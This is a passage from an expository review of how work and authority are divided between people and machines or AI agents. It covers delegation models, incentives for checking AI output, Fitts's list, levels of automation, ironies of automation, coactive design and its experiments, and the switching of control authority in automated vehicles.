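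The gain depends on her judging *α* correctly. If she believes it is 0.8 but it is really 0.3, her payoff with the upgraded machine is only about 43, while the right amount of checking would have given her 54. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) studies a related choice, in which people either delegate a decision to a generative AI without effort or spend attention understanding the problem themselves. When a problem is very hard to understand, the AI can choose far more accurately than the person despite its bias. But people decide whether to delegate based on their beliefs about the AI, which may be wrong.

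The principal can learn a good deal about her congruence with a human buyer by talking to him. Managers pass on their plans and values through training and conversation, and can ask whether a subordinate understands why something matters. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that the principal has to spell out her plans and values for an AI agent beforehand, in a form that the agent can follow and she can inspect later.

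Overload and urgency carry over fully to work with AI agents, because both limit the human's attention. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a model of several AI agents working for one person, the agents' requests for clarification compete for her time, and each request carries separate penalties for notifying her, answering and waiting. Reviewers of AI-written software already face a version of this problem. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the related question of span of control, or how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

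*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system can also gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs between them, even if managers keep the formal sign-off. For example, a head of purchasing who receives a shortlist of three suppliers from the system may compare them carefully and never learn that a fourth was better.

*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) uses the terms "formal authority" and "real authority" differently from Aghion and Tirole, whose model it says it extends to pairs of humans and AI systems. It associates formal authority with the AI's better information and real authority with the worker's judgement of the context. In the original model, better information is a source of real authority.

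### Choosing between a human and an AI

The AI can also act for the principal, as in Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. There, the AI learns the value of every project with probability *E*, without effort, and then identifies the one the principal prefers. A human agent, who has his own preferences, learns the values with probability *e*. The principal decides whether the AI or the agent has the final say. The other can only report what it found, and the one with the final say uses that report if it has found nothing itself.

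If the AI has authority, the principal's payoff is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, as in the original model but without her cost of effort. If the human has authority, it is *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*. The human works less when the AI has authority, because his findings then count only if the AI finds nothing. Athey and colleagues call this "falling asleep at the wheel". He also works less as the AI improves, even if he keeps authority, unless the AI's choices are almost useless to him.

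A better AI can therefore leave the principal worse off. Suppose *B* = 100, *α* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.5, with *b* and the human's effort cost as in the purchasing example. Without an AI, the human always learns the answer and the principal gets 90. If she adds an AI that finds the best project half the time and the human keeps authority, his effort falls to 0.75 and she gets 80. If the AI has authority instead, his effort falls to 0.5 and she gets 72.5. An AI with authority would have to find the best project about 89% of the time for her to do as well as without one. The losses are this large because the human is so well aligned with her and cuts his effort so much in response to the AI. A better AI would help if his effort hardly changed.

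Under the working paper's simple condition for this type of cost, the AI should have authority whenever *αβ* is at most 1. Neither *α* nor *β* can exceed 1, so this condition would always give the AI authority, which contradicts the example. The error comes from inverting the ratio of the human's two effort levels. The payoff functions are correct, and so is the paper's separate result that the AI should have authority whenever *E* is at least *α*.

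Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer might deliberately choose a less reliable AI so that the human keeps making an effort. The employer might even choose an AI whose recommendations the human dislikes, so that the human tries harder to find an alternative. But a nearly perfect AI should take over. These conclusions assume that only the chance to influence the choice motivates the human, so an employer who can reward effort in other ways has less reason to weaken the AI.

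Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested how the quality of an AI affects the effort people make, in a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 CVs for a software engineering job and judged the candidates only on their mathematical ability, for which Dell'Acqua had test scores. Recruiters worked with a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and knew which they had. Those with a better AI spent less time on the CVs and judged them less accurately than those with a weaker one. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. The recruiters always made the final choice, so the experiment doesn't show who should hold authority.

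People may accept a machine's proposal even when they know they could do better. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models this choice, taking into account the effort of working out an answer. Suppose a correct decision is worth £10 more than a wrong one, and the effort of working it out is equivalent to losing £1. A reviewer who would be right 90% of the time does best to accept the advice of any AI that is right more than 80% of the time. An employer who cares only about accuracy would want the reviewer to work out the answer whenever the AI was right less than 90% of the time.

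Paying reviewers for accuracy does little to make them check carefully when the AI rarely errs. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a worker who checks an AI's output and can correct its mistakes. If the worker's pay is proportional to accuracy, the minimum pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the AI is wrong. Reducing the AI's error rate from one in ten to one in a thousand therefore raises that minimum a hundredfold. More elaborate payment rules can slow this growth, but under any rule based only on observed accuracy, the required pay grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

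Their remedy is for the employer to plant errors in a known fraction *ρ* of the AI's answers and pay a bonus for each one the worker corrects. In their simplest example, where the worker values money in proportion to its amount, effort equals *ρ* times the bonus and no longer depends on the AI's accuracy. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, in units where full effort costs 0.5, the worker catches half of the errors, both planted and real. The method works only if workers can't tell planted errors from real ones. The employer also has to know the right answers to the tasks with planted errors, which is easier when labelling images than when choosing a supplier.

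## Assigning tasks by what people and machines do best

Engineers who design systems for people and machines usually begin with the tasks. Function allocation is the process of deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. In the simplest version, a designer splits the work into steps, compares how well a person and a machine would do each one, and gives each step to whichever would do it better. The designer then checks that the steps left for people make up a job someone can do.

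In a parcel depot, a machine reads printed addresses faster than any clerk, so it gets the reading, and the clerks get the parcels with torn or smudged labels. Each assignment makes sense on its own, but a clerk who used to see one bad label every half hour now handles nothing else. The Usability Body of Knowledge's *Function Allocation* lists fatigue, cost, hazards, ethical issues and people's own wish to do the task among the things a designer should consider. In robotics, *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that account for a worker's physical fatigue, mental load and preferences, and that can change the roles during the work.

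### Fitts's list

The best-known comparison of people and machines comes from a report on the future of air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951). The report contains eleven statements about what people do better and what machines do better. Engineers call them Fitts's list, after the report's editor, the psychologist Paul Fitts.

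According to the list, people are better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling it at the right moment, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general rule), and exercising judgement. It lists machines as better at reacting quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

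AI and other advances have overturned several entries that favoured people. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries to judge all eleven statements again. The respondents thought machines were now better at detection, perception and long-term memory. These are only opinions, but computers had by then outperformed people at recognising faces and reading lips, at least under certain conditions. According to the 1951 report, nobody had yet built a machine that reasons inductively. Machine learning now does this routinely when it derives a rule from examples.

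Improvisation and judgement are harder to score. An AI agent that drops a failed plan and writes another is improvising in some sense, and statistical formulas were already competing with human judgement in 2000. But the list doesn't define judgement precisely enough to tell when a machine has overtaken people. AI has also weakened one of the entries that favoured machines, because a language model may handle the same routine request differently on two occasions, which the machines of 1951 did not do.

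Fitts and his co-authors knew that the entries would become outdated, and wrote that they could not foresee what machines people would build. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list because its general principle has lasted, even though some entries have not. They treat it as a theory whose central prediction is that people automate a function when a machine does it better. The theory leaves out a good deal, including job satisfaction, the organisation around the system, and tasks that people and machines do equally well or badly.

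If designers follow that principle while machines keep improving, people have less and less to do. Jordan raised this problem in 1963, in *Allocation of functions between man and machines in automated systems*. He accepted the facts in Fitts's list, but argued that comparing people with machines was the wrong way to use them. To make the comparison, a designer has to describe the person's work in terms that also fit a machine. Once the description is exact enough, an engineer can build a machine to do the work, and the person becomes unnecessary.

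Jordan proposed treating people and machines as complementary. He wrote that people are flexible but inconsistent while machines are consistent but inflexible, so a designer should ask how each can make up for what the other lacks. Fitts himself recognised in 1962 that someone who understands how a person performs a function should be able to build a machine to do it. By then he called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

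Jordan's description of machines is also out of date, but people and machines need only make different mistakes to complement each other. Suppose a radiologist misses 100 of every 1,000 tumours and a program misses 50. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 5 of the same tumours. If the program's 50 are all among the radiologist's 100, the radiologist finds no tumours that the program missed. A hospital that compared only error rates would give the job to the program in both cases. To decide whether a radiologist should work with the program, the hospital has to compare which tumours each one misses and count the false alarms.

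### Levels of automation

Fitts's list assigns each function entirely to either people or machines. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank described ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. The table paraphrases the version that *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
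| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

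If the operator does nothing, a level 5 system waits, while a level 6 system goes ahead. From level 7 upwards, the person can at most undo what the computer has done, and at levels 8 and 9 may not know that it has acted. At levels 2 to 4, the person still decides, but the computer gains influence by choosing which options the person considers, for example when it shows a head of purchasing only a shortlist.

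Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels of automation more seriously than he and his colleagues expected. On this scale, a person loses control whenever a machine does more, which isn't always true. A drone's stabiliser takes over part of the flying but lets the pilot position the camera more precisely.

### Four steps, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies the levels of automation separately to four steps of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate one step almost completely and leave another to a person.

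An air traffic controller's work keeping aircraft apart illustrates the scheme. Radar and onboard transmitters collect each aircraft's position and put it on her screen. She neither approves nor vetoes the readings, so acquisition is close to level 10. The equipment and the people who chose and maintain it control what she can know. If a transmitter fails and its aircraft disappears from the screen, the remaining steps may go ahead as if the aircraft did not exist.

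A program then analyses the positions and warns the controller that two aircraft will pass too close in six minutes. It runs by itself and always shows her the result, which corresponds to level 7. The program largely controls which pairs of aircraft get her attention, but she can still study the positions and find a conflict it has missed.

The program suggests that one aircraft climb, which puts the decision at level 4. The controller has the right to turn the other aircraft instead, but how much control she has in practice depends on whether she has time to think of an alternative. She then gives the instruction by radio without help from the program, so the action is at level 1. She can withhold the instruction, but if she gives it, the pilot controls whether the aircraft climbs.

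Averaging the four levels would misdescribe this system. The average is 5.5, which roughly corresponds to a computer that acts once someone approves, and no step works that way. Keeping the levels separate also makes it possible to see what a proposed change would do. Suppose a manager wants the program to send its instruction automatically unless the controller objects within 15 seconds. Acquisition and analysis would stay the same, but if the controller needs 30 seconds to check the suggestion, she would have the authority to stop the instruction but not enough time to judge whether she should.

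*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual, partially automated and fully automated systems for locating and attacking targets. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots tracked less accurately with the manual system than with either automated one, and they responded faster to a monitoring task under partial than under full automation. The researchers concluded that performance alone justifies leaving the final release to pilots, although they tested only one task and one way of dividing it.

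### Skill, rules, knowledge and expertise

Cummings suggests assigning tasks by the kind of thinking they require and how uncertain the situation is. She starts from the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour, and adds expertise as a fourth kind.

Skill-based tasks are those that become automatic with practice, such as holding an aircraft at a set height. The pilot compares the actual height with the intended one and corrects the difference. Cummings considers these tasks the best candidates for automation if the sensors are reliable. People have trouble concentrating for more than 20 to 30 minutes, and their muscles respond with a delay of about half a second. Machines can even be too consistent. Driverless mining trucks followed exactly the same path and wore ruts in the road, so engineers had to program some variation into their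 routes.

Rule-based tasks involve selecting a procedure and following it. When an engine warning light comes on, for example, a pilot finds the right page in a manual and works through the steps. A computer follows steps more reliably than a person, but it also has to select the right procedure, and a single alarm can have several causes. Cummings would automate these tasks if the rules are well established, and otherwise have people and computers share them.

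Knowledge-based tasks arise when no procedure covers the situation and someone has to make a plan from an understanding of how things work. In 2009, for example, the captain of an airliner that had lost its engines near New York had to choose between trying to reach an airport and landing on the Hudson River. Cummings proposes using computers to organise and filter information for such decisions. She defines expertise as coming from the use of knowledge under very different conditions, so a pilot who has dealt with many system failures is more of an expert than one who has flown the same number of hours without any.

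The Hudson landing also shows that a single flight can include tasks from more than one category. The captain decided where to land, but the aircraft's computers calculated the best gliding speed and kept adjusting its trim and pitch, which pilots find difficult. For the controller, separating two aircraft on a clear day is mostly rule-based work, but it becomes knowledge-based when a storm closes the usual routes and a pilot stops answering the radio. The division of work may therefore need to change with the conditions.

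Cummings wrote in 2014 that knowledge-based reasoning and expertise were beyond computers for the time being. To show how immature machine learning still was, she cited a program that learned from unlabelled images and recognised cats with 15.8% accuracy. AI systems have since taken on much of the work she reserved for people, such as planning software and working out why it fails.

Apart from improvements in machines, the scheme is also limited because Rasmussen's categories describe how people do a task, and a machine may do it differently. Chess, for example, requires expertise from a person, but a computer can play it largely by searching through possible moves. The categories are therefore a better guide to what people find hard than to what a machine can do. Cummings's questions about whether the sensors are good enough and how much the surroundings can change are still useful for any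 system.

### The work left over for people

All these methods have to deal with the tasks left over after automation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave people the difficult job of monitoring a machine that rarely fails and taking over when it does. By then the operator may be out of practice, and the problem is likely to be one that the designers could not automate. Bainbridge concluded that people who run highly automated systems need more training than before.

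Fitts and his co-authors had already warned of much of this in the 1951 report. They wrote that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill at flying by hand. They advised great caution in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. They also pointed out that a controller can make sensible decisions in an emergency only after following the traffic for a short time beforehand. De Winter and Dodou agree with another researcher that people cite the report far more often than they read it.

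Cummings describes an accident that fits Bainbridge's argument. In 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed after ice caused its speed sensors to give the pilots false information. Cummings attributes the crash to pilot error and says the crew lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope with the uncertainty. One crash isn't enough to establish how often automation leaves people unprepared, or to distinguish lost skill from poor training. Bainbridge's point about practice also has some experimental support. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a 2016 study in which people retained their skills better when they had periods of manual work. A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires designers to give users an active role at every level of automation.

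Dekker and Woods (2002) reject the procedure of comparing and assigning. They argue that a machine changes the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, rather than simply replacing a person in one part of it. If a program starts warning the controller about conflicts, she may stop scanning the screen for them herself. Her job then becomes judging the program's warnings, a task that was not on the list the designer divided up. In 1998, a panel of specialists similarly warned that controllers who came to rely on computer advice might become worse at resolving conflicts.

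Parasuraman and colleagues accept that automation changes what people do, and see this as a reason to choose its type and level carefully. Dekker and Woods instead want designers to ask how people and machines can get along. De Winter and Dodou reply that an engineer can't tell from theories of cooperation whether to automate a given function, and that these theories are hard to test. Lintern, another critic, argues that people who want to work with engineers can't give up function allocation altogether.

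A designer has to decide what the machine will do. Dekker and Woods are right that this decision also creates new tasks, so the designer has to watch people use a prototype before judging the division of work. Later methods such as coactive design build on this by starting from what team members need from each other.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

In a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) found that higher degrees of automation improved performance when the automation worked but tended to worsen it when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. People who depend on a machine know less about the current situation, so they find it harder to take over.

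Heavy automation can still be the better choice even if it makes operators worse at handling failures. Suppose it reduces errors in routine cases from 2% to 1%, but raises the share of failures that operators mishandle from 20% to 60%. If all errors are equally harmful, heavy automation is better as long as it fails in fewer than about one case in 41. If a mishandled failure is ten times as harmful as a routine error, heavy automation is better only if it fails in fewer than about one case in 400.

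More reliable technology should strengthen the case for heavy automation, but according to the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, as a system becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over. In the example, the 60% might then rise as failures became rarer. An estimate of the benefit of a more reliable system would therefore be wrong if it assumed that operators stay equally alert.

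The National Academies committee gives different advice for different steps of a task. It considers AI least likely to leave people unaware of what is happening when it helps them gather and understand information. It expects the most trouble from AI that completes a whole function, from collecting data to acting on it. Intermediate levels of automation keep people more aware than full automation does, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

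Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models of this kind can guide the design of real plants. They draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of people controlling complex industrial processes, and say the models were of little use in predicting how well operators performed. They did not find the trade-off that the pooled experiments suggest.

The difference may come from the people and the setting. Plant operators have years of training and work in crews with alarms and written procedures to rely on, whereas participants in a laboratory experiment have often learned the task that day. But studies with professional operators usually involve few people, so they can miss a real effect.

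Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, who defends levels of automation as a way to study how automation affects people. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that Kaber's paper opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on how to study automation. The two sides agree that researchers should move from artificial tasks towards the problems that designers of real systems face, but they disagree about how useful the existing models are.

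The National Academies committee sided with Kaber and Endsley against critics of the levels of automation. It also listed the lumberjack effect among the findings that may apply to teams of people and AI. But the experiments behind that finding don't show that the effect holds for an experienced crew in a plant, and Jamieson and Skraaning's experience suggests that it may not. A plant designer who needs to know how well operators will recover when automation fails can put them in a realistic simulator and make it fail without warning.

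## Designing roles around how members depend on each other

Two people carrying a sofa downstairs could divide the job by each taking one end, but they would still have to coordinate much of what they do. The person at the bottom is walking backwards and needs the other to say where the next step is, and each has to stop when the other does. A designer who assigns tasks one at a time can easily miss this coordination.

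Coactive design starts with how team members depend on each other. Before deciding who does a task, the designer asks how they could support each other while doing it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) set out the method for teams of people and robots in *Coactive Design*. In their view, research on teamwork gives engineers lists of good qualities, such as clear roles and effective communication, but little help in turning those qualities into software and screens.

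### Required and optional dependence

Johnson and colleagues use "capacity" to mean the ability to do an activity competently alone. A member who lacks part of that capacity is dependent. The dependence is hard, or required, if the joint work can't go ahead without support. For example, a robot that can lift only 50 pounds has a hard dependence on a colleague when the load weighs 60 pounds.

Soft, or opportunistic, dependence arises when members could manage separately but would do better by helping each other. A courier can finish her round without hearing from a colleague that a road is closed, but the message may save her half an hour. Johnson and colleagues suggest that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependence. They base this on their own observations and give no measurements.

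Meeting one dependence often creates another. A blind person may rely on a guide dog to see the way, but then needs a means of telling the dog where to go. A designer who listed only the needs the person had before getting the dog would miss this one.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Members who support each other need to know what the others are doing and be able to influence it. Coactive design therefore looks for three properties:

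- Observability means that others can see the relevant parts of a member's status, and what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability means that others can rely on a member's actions when they plan their own.
- Directability means that members can influence each other's behaviour, whether by commands, suggestions or warnings.

A hospital delivery robot lacks observability if it doesn't report its position, because a nurse waiting for medicine can't tell whether it is late or stuck. It lacks predictability if it reports its position but uses a different lift each time, because the nurse doesn't know where to meet it. It lacks directability if it always takes the same route but nobody can make it wait while staff move a patient's bed.

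All three were missing in a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007), as Johnson and colleagues interpret it. A science team worked with a robot in a desert but couldn't watch it carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to sort out problems. They also didn't understand why it made certain decisions, and they had no authority over some actions that only the robot could perform.

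The three properties apply to people as well as machines, since a robot may need to predict what its human partner is about to do. The designer aims for just enough of each property to support the chosen ways of working together, because a screen that reports everything can make the one fact that matters hard to find.

### The interdependence analysis table

The designer works out these ways of working together in an interdependence analysis table. The designer first breaks the task into subtasks and lists the capacities each one needs, then considers each member in turn as the performer of a subtask, with the others as possible supporters. The designer gives every member a colour, whose meaning depends on whether that member is the performer or a supporter.

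| Colour | As performer | As supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the subtask | Can make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Can make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Can supply capacity that the performer lacks |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Can't help |

Suppose an archivist, a porter and a robot have to move a 40 kg box of records from a storeroom to a van. The archivist has injured her back and can't lift or push anything heavy. The labels on the boxes are written in code. The archivist knows the code well, the robot sometimes misreads it, and the porter can't read it at all. The robot can tow a trolley but sometimes misjudges whether it can get past an obstacle. In the next table, the first colour in each cell is the performer's rating, and the supporters' ratings follow in brackets.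 If the performer's rating is red, the cell has no supporters' ratings because there is no work to support.

| Subtask and capacity | Robot performs | Archivist performs | Porter performs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the box (read the labels) | Yellow (archivist yellow, porter red) | Green (robot green, porter red) | Red |
| Put it on a trolley (lift 40 kg) | Orange (archivist red, porter orange) | Red | Orange (archivist red, robot orange) |
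| Check the load (see whether it is secure) | Red | Green (robot red, porter green) | Green (robot red, archivist green) |
| Take it to the van (move the trolley and judge obstacles) | Yellow (archivist yellow, porter yellow) | Red | Green (archivist green, robot red) |

Either the robot or the archivist can find the box. The porter and the robot have to lift it together. Either the archivist or the porter can check the load, and either the robot or the porter can move the trolley. That makes 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible divisions of the work, not counting the choice of where to add optional help.

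The lift is the weak point because it requires both the porter and the robot. If the porter goes home or the robot's battery runs out, the job stops. A designer who asked only who lifts best would miss this problem. A second porter strong enough to replace either of them would solve it. Finding the box is less fragile, but if the archivist leaves, nobody can correct the robot when it misreads a label.

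The designer then chooses which forms of support to build and derives the requirements from them. A robot that Fong designed in 2001 had the same difficulty with obstacles as the one in the storeroom. When it could not tell whether it could drive through something, it sent a picture to a person's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question. The person had to see the obstacle (observability), count on the robot to ask before going on (predictability) and change its behaviour by answering (directability). If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself, so its dependence on the person was soft.

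After building each feature, the designer checks the table again, because a change in one place can remove support elsewhere. The method does not determine which features to build, and Johnson and colleagues expect this choice to remain more of an art than a science.

### Blocks World for Teams

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (2012), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues tested what happens when designers make a machine more autonomous but neglect how it and its partner depend on each other. They used Blocks World for Teams, a computer game in which players collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Each team had one person and one software agent. They couldn't see each other, and each could see only the blocks in the room it was in.

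To rule out failures caused by trusting a faulty machine, the researchers programmed the agent to do every job efficiently and remember everything it had seen. It told its partner when it had completed a task but shared nothing else, including which blocks it had found or what it planned to do next.

The participants were 24 students at Delft University of Technology, aged 19 to 39. They practised until they were proficient and then played once under each of four conditions.

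| Condition | What the person told the agent | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each basic action, such as going to a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing beyond the details of those actions |
| 3 | Which colour to find or deliver | Which rooms to search |
| 4 | To achieve the goal | Everything, including which block to fetch |

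The researchers expected a more autonomous agent to be less of a burden but harder to follow. They also expected that, at some point, the difficulty of following the agent would outweigh the reduced burden, so the most autonomous agent would not produce the best team.

The first two predictions held. Participants ranked the agent as less demanding to work with as its autonomy rose (the test statistic was 34.2, and any value above 7.8 was significant at the 5% level). They also gave it fewer commands. But they found it harder to keep track of what the agent was doing and would do next (49.7 on the same test).

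The evidence on performance is weaker. As predicted, average completion times improved and then worsened as autonomy rose, but the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds between runs, while a typical mistake, such as fetching a block that the partner already had, might add 30 seconds. Johnson and colleagues point out that 83% of participants did not get their fastest time in condition 4, but that is not far above the 75% expected by chance if all four conditions were equally good.

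The agent spent much less time idle as its autonomy rose, yet the teams entered about the same number of rooms and delivered about the same number of boxes. In condition 4, the two players sometimes carried blocks of the same colour at once. This rarely happened in the other conditions, because the agent did not choose its own blocks in them. The agent also got in the person's way at the doors far more often in condition 4. Players lost ten boxes in the whole experiment, five of them in condition 4 and three in condition 1, but ten is too few to support much of a conclusion.

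When asked which team had performed best, 63% of participants chose condition 3 and 17% chose condition 4. They also preferred to play again with the agent from condition 3, this time by a statistically significant margin (22.2). One participant described it as "automatic, but still have control".

In the experiment, greater autonomy reduced the burden on the person, but it also made the agent harder to follow and did not reliably make the team faster. The experiment doesn't show that better support for interdependence would have helped, because no condition included any. The agent in condition 4 might have done very well if it had announced which block it was fetching. A fair test would give the same agent to two groups and let it share its plans with only one of them.

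### A robot competition

The best result for coactive design comes from a contest that its developers entered in 2013, held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Twenty-six teams from eight countries remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot, which had to walk over rough ground, attach a hose and turn on a valve, and drive a car. Every command or picture took at least half a second to arrive, and the organisers rewarded teams for sending little data, partly to encourage them to build autonomous robots.

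The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, which included some of the method's developers, accepted a penalty for sending more data so that its operator could stay involved. It won with 52 of a possible 60 points, ahead of the runner-up's 39.

Johnson and colleagues describe how the table guided their work on picking up the hose. The operator could easily recognise the hose on video, so the team didn't write software to do it. Only the robot could keep its balance, because the delay was too long for the operator to help. The team therefore put a lot of effort into making the robot walk reliably. Both the operator and the robot could position the robot's hand, but neither was fully reliable, so the team supported both methods.

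The team also tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. This failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't detect whether it had gripped the hose, and the operator had no chance to check during the replay. Playing the recording one step at a time let the operator spot a problem, but the operator could then only abandon the attempt and record a new script. The team finally let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. During the hose tasks in the competition, 8 of the 50 scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time.

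Backup methods mattered even though the team rarely used them. The operator issued 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. The remaining 1% moved the robot's joints individually, and without that option the team would have failed three of its five hose runs.

These examples show how the method works in practice, but the competition can't separate the method's effect from other differences between the teams, such as their programmers' skill or the quality of their walking software. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. They also credit it with saving development time, but nobody measured that saving against another method.

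### What the method costs and who else has tried it

Filling in the table takes time. A team of three needs up to nine ratings for each subtask, because each member is rated as the performer and the other two are rated on how well they could support that member. A team of six needs up to 36, so a task with 40 subtasks could require 1,440 ratings. The designer also has to rate an AI agent again whenever an update changes what it does well.

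The original table also leaves out permission. If the archive's insurer didn't allow the porter to take a trolley into the street, the table would still rate him green for moving the box. In *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) extend the table to cover this. For each subtask, they ask whether the person alone, the machine alone, or both together can do the work, are willing to do it, and have the permission and opportunity. An arrangement must meet all of these conditions. In their kitchen example, the machine isn't allowed to hold a knife, so only the person can chop the potatoes. The person doesn't know how to fry and is afraid of getting burnt, so the machine has to do the frying alone.

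Four researchers tried an early version of the table in pairs and found it overwhelming to fill in, so Centeio Jorge and colleagues shortened it. Two firefighters and three researchers then had 20 minutes to apply the new version to a robot searching a burning building. The evaluation suggested that the table could help people make decisions and explain them to each other. It did not test whether teams designed with the table perform better. It was also not fully independent, since Jonker also helped develop coactive design.

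### Which environments suit coactive design

The developers of coactive design see it as an alternative to choosing a level of automation. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is narrow enough. A driverless car that can follow a road but can't deal with traffic is fully autonomous on an empty road but only partly autonomous in a city.

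They also argue that a designer can learn little from a level of autonomy about how a change will affect the team. Suppose a computer lists some options and waits for a person to ask it to choose one. If it starts choosing without being asked, its level of autonomy rises. The interdependence table would also show that the person no longer sees the options or decides when the computer chooses.

Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2023), in *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats*, see a place for both fixed levels and coactive design. They compare both with mixed-initiative design, in which a person or a machine can step in whenever it is best suited to contribute. In theory, they argue, fixed levels work well when the environment is simple and changes slowly, because designers can decide beforehand who does what. Coactive design should cope better when the environment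 is complex or changes quickly, because team members keep each other informed, though much of that communication is wasted in a simple environment.

They applied the comparison to a fighter aircraft whose drones fly ahead to find enemy air defences. Complexity here is the number of radars, launchers and other parts of those defences, and rapid change comes from enemy aircraft that appear during the mission. The next table gives their ratings, which draw on workshops with military officers. Each cell lists the quality of coordination first and the cost second.

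| Environment | Levels of automation | Mixed-initiative design | Coactive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | High, medium | Very high, high | Medium, high |
| High complexity | High, high | High, high | Medium, medium |
| Rapid change | Medium, high | High, high | Medium, medium |

Stensrud and colleagues consider these ratings largely consistent with their theory, but the table supports only part of it. Coactive design never scores above medium for coordination, even in the environments that should suit it best, where its advantage is lower cost. The ratings are preliminary judgements about one kind of mission and are not based on an experiment.

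They also suggest combining the approaches. A pilot could start with a prearranged plan that gives each drone its part, which makes the drones predictable and reduces communication. If enemy aircraft then appeared, the pilot and the drones could share what they saw and adjust the plan together.

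## Changing who is in control while the work goes on

When a pilot and several drones redivide their work during a mission, someone needs the right to make the change. This right, called change authority, is separate from control authority, which lets a team member steer, fly or lift under the current arrangement. In an airliner, both pilots have control authority, but only the captain can decide who uses it. If the co-pilot is flying, the captain can take over at any time by announcing "I take control", and the co-pilot answers "You have it".

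### Possible and permitted divisions

Engineers on HAVEit, the European project on highly automated vehicles, use a diagram to show who can do what and who may change the division of control. A scale runs from fully manual to fully automated driving. A bar above the scale covers the divisions that the driver can handle, and a bar below covers those that the automation can handle. A division is possible only where the bars overlap. On a difficult road, for example, the driver might cope only if the automation does at least 60% of the driving, while the automation needs the driver to do at least 20%. The possible divisions then run from 60% to 80% automated.

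Shorter bars mark the car's modes, which are the divisions that the designers permit. For example, the car might have one mode with 50% automation and another with 70%. On the difficult road, only the 70% mode is usable, even if the driver has permission to select either. Arrows show who may switch between modes. A solid arrow means that a member may make the switch, and a dashed arrow means that the member may only propose it.

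The next table describes three situations in HAVEit.

| Situation | What is possible | What is permitted | Who may switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | Any division | Assisted, semi-automated and highly automated modes | The driver, while the automation may only make suggestions |
| Poor sensor data | Any division that doesn't rely heavily on the automation | Assisted and semi-automated modes | The driver |
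| Emergency with no time for the driver to react | Only divisions that leave the driving to the automation | Full automation for the emergency | The automation may take over, and the driver may take control back |

Each diagram covers only one situation, so designers need a new diagram whenever a change in the weather, the sensors or the driver's alertness affects what a member can do.

### Trading control and blending it

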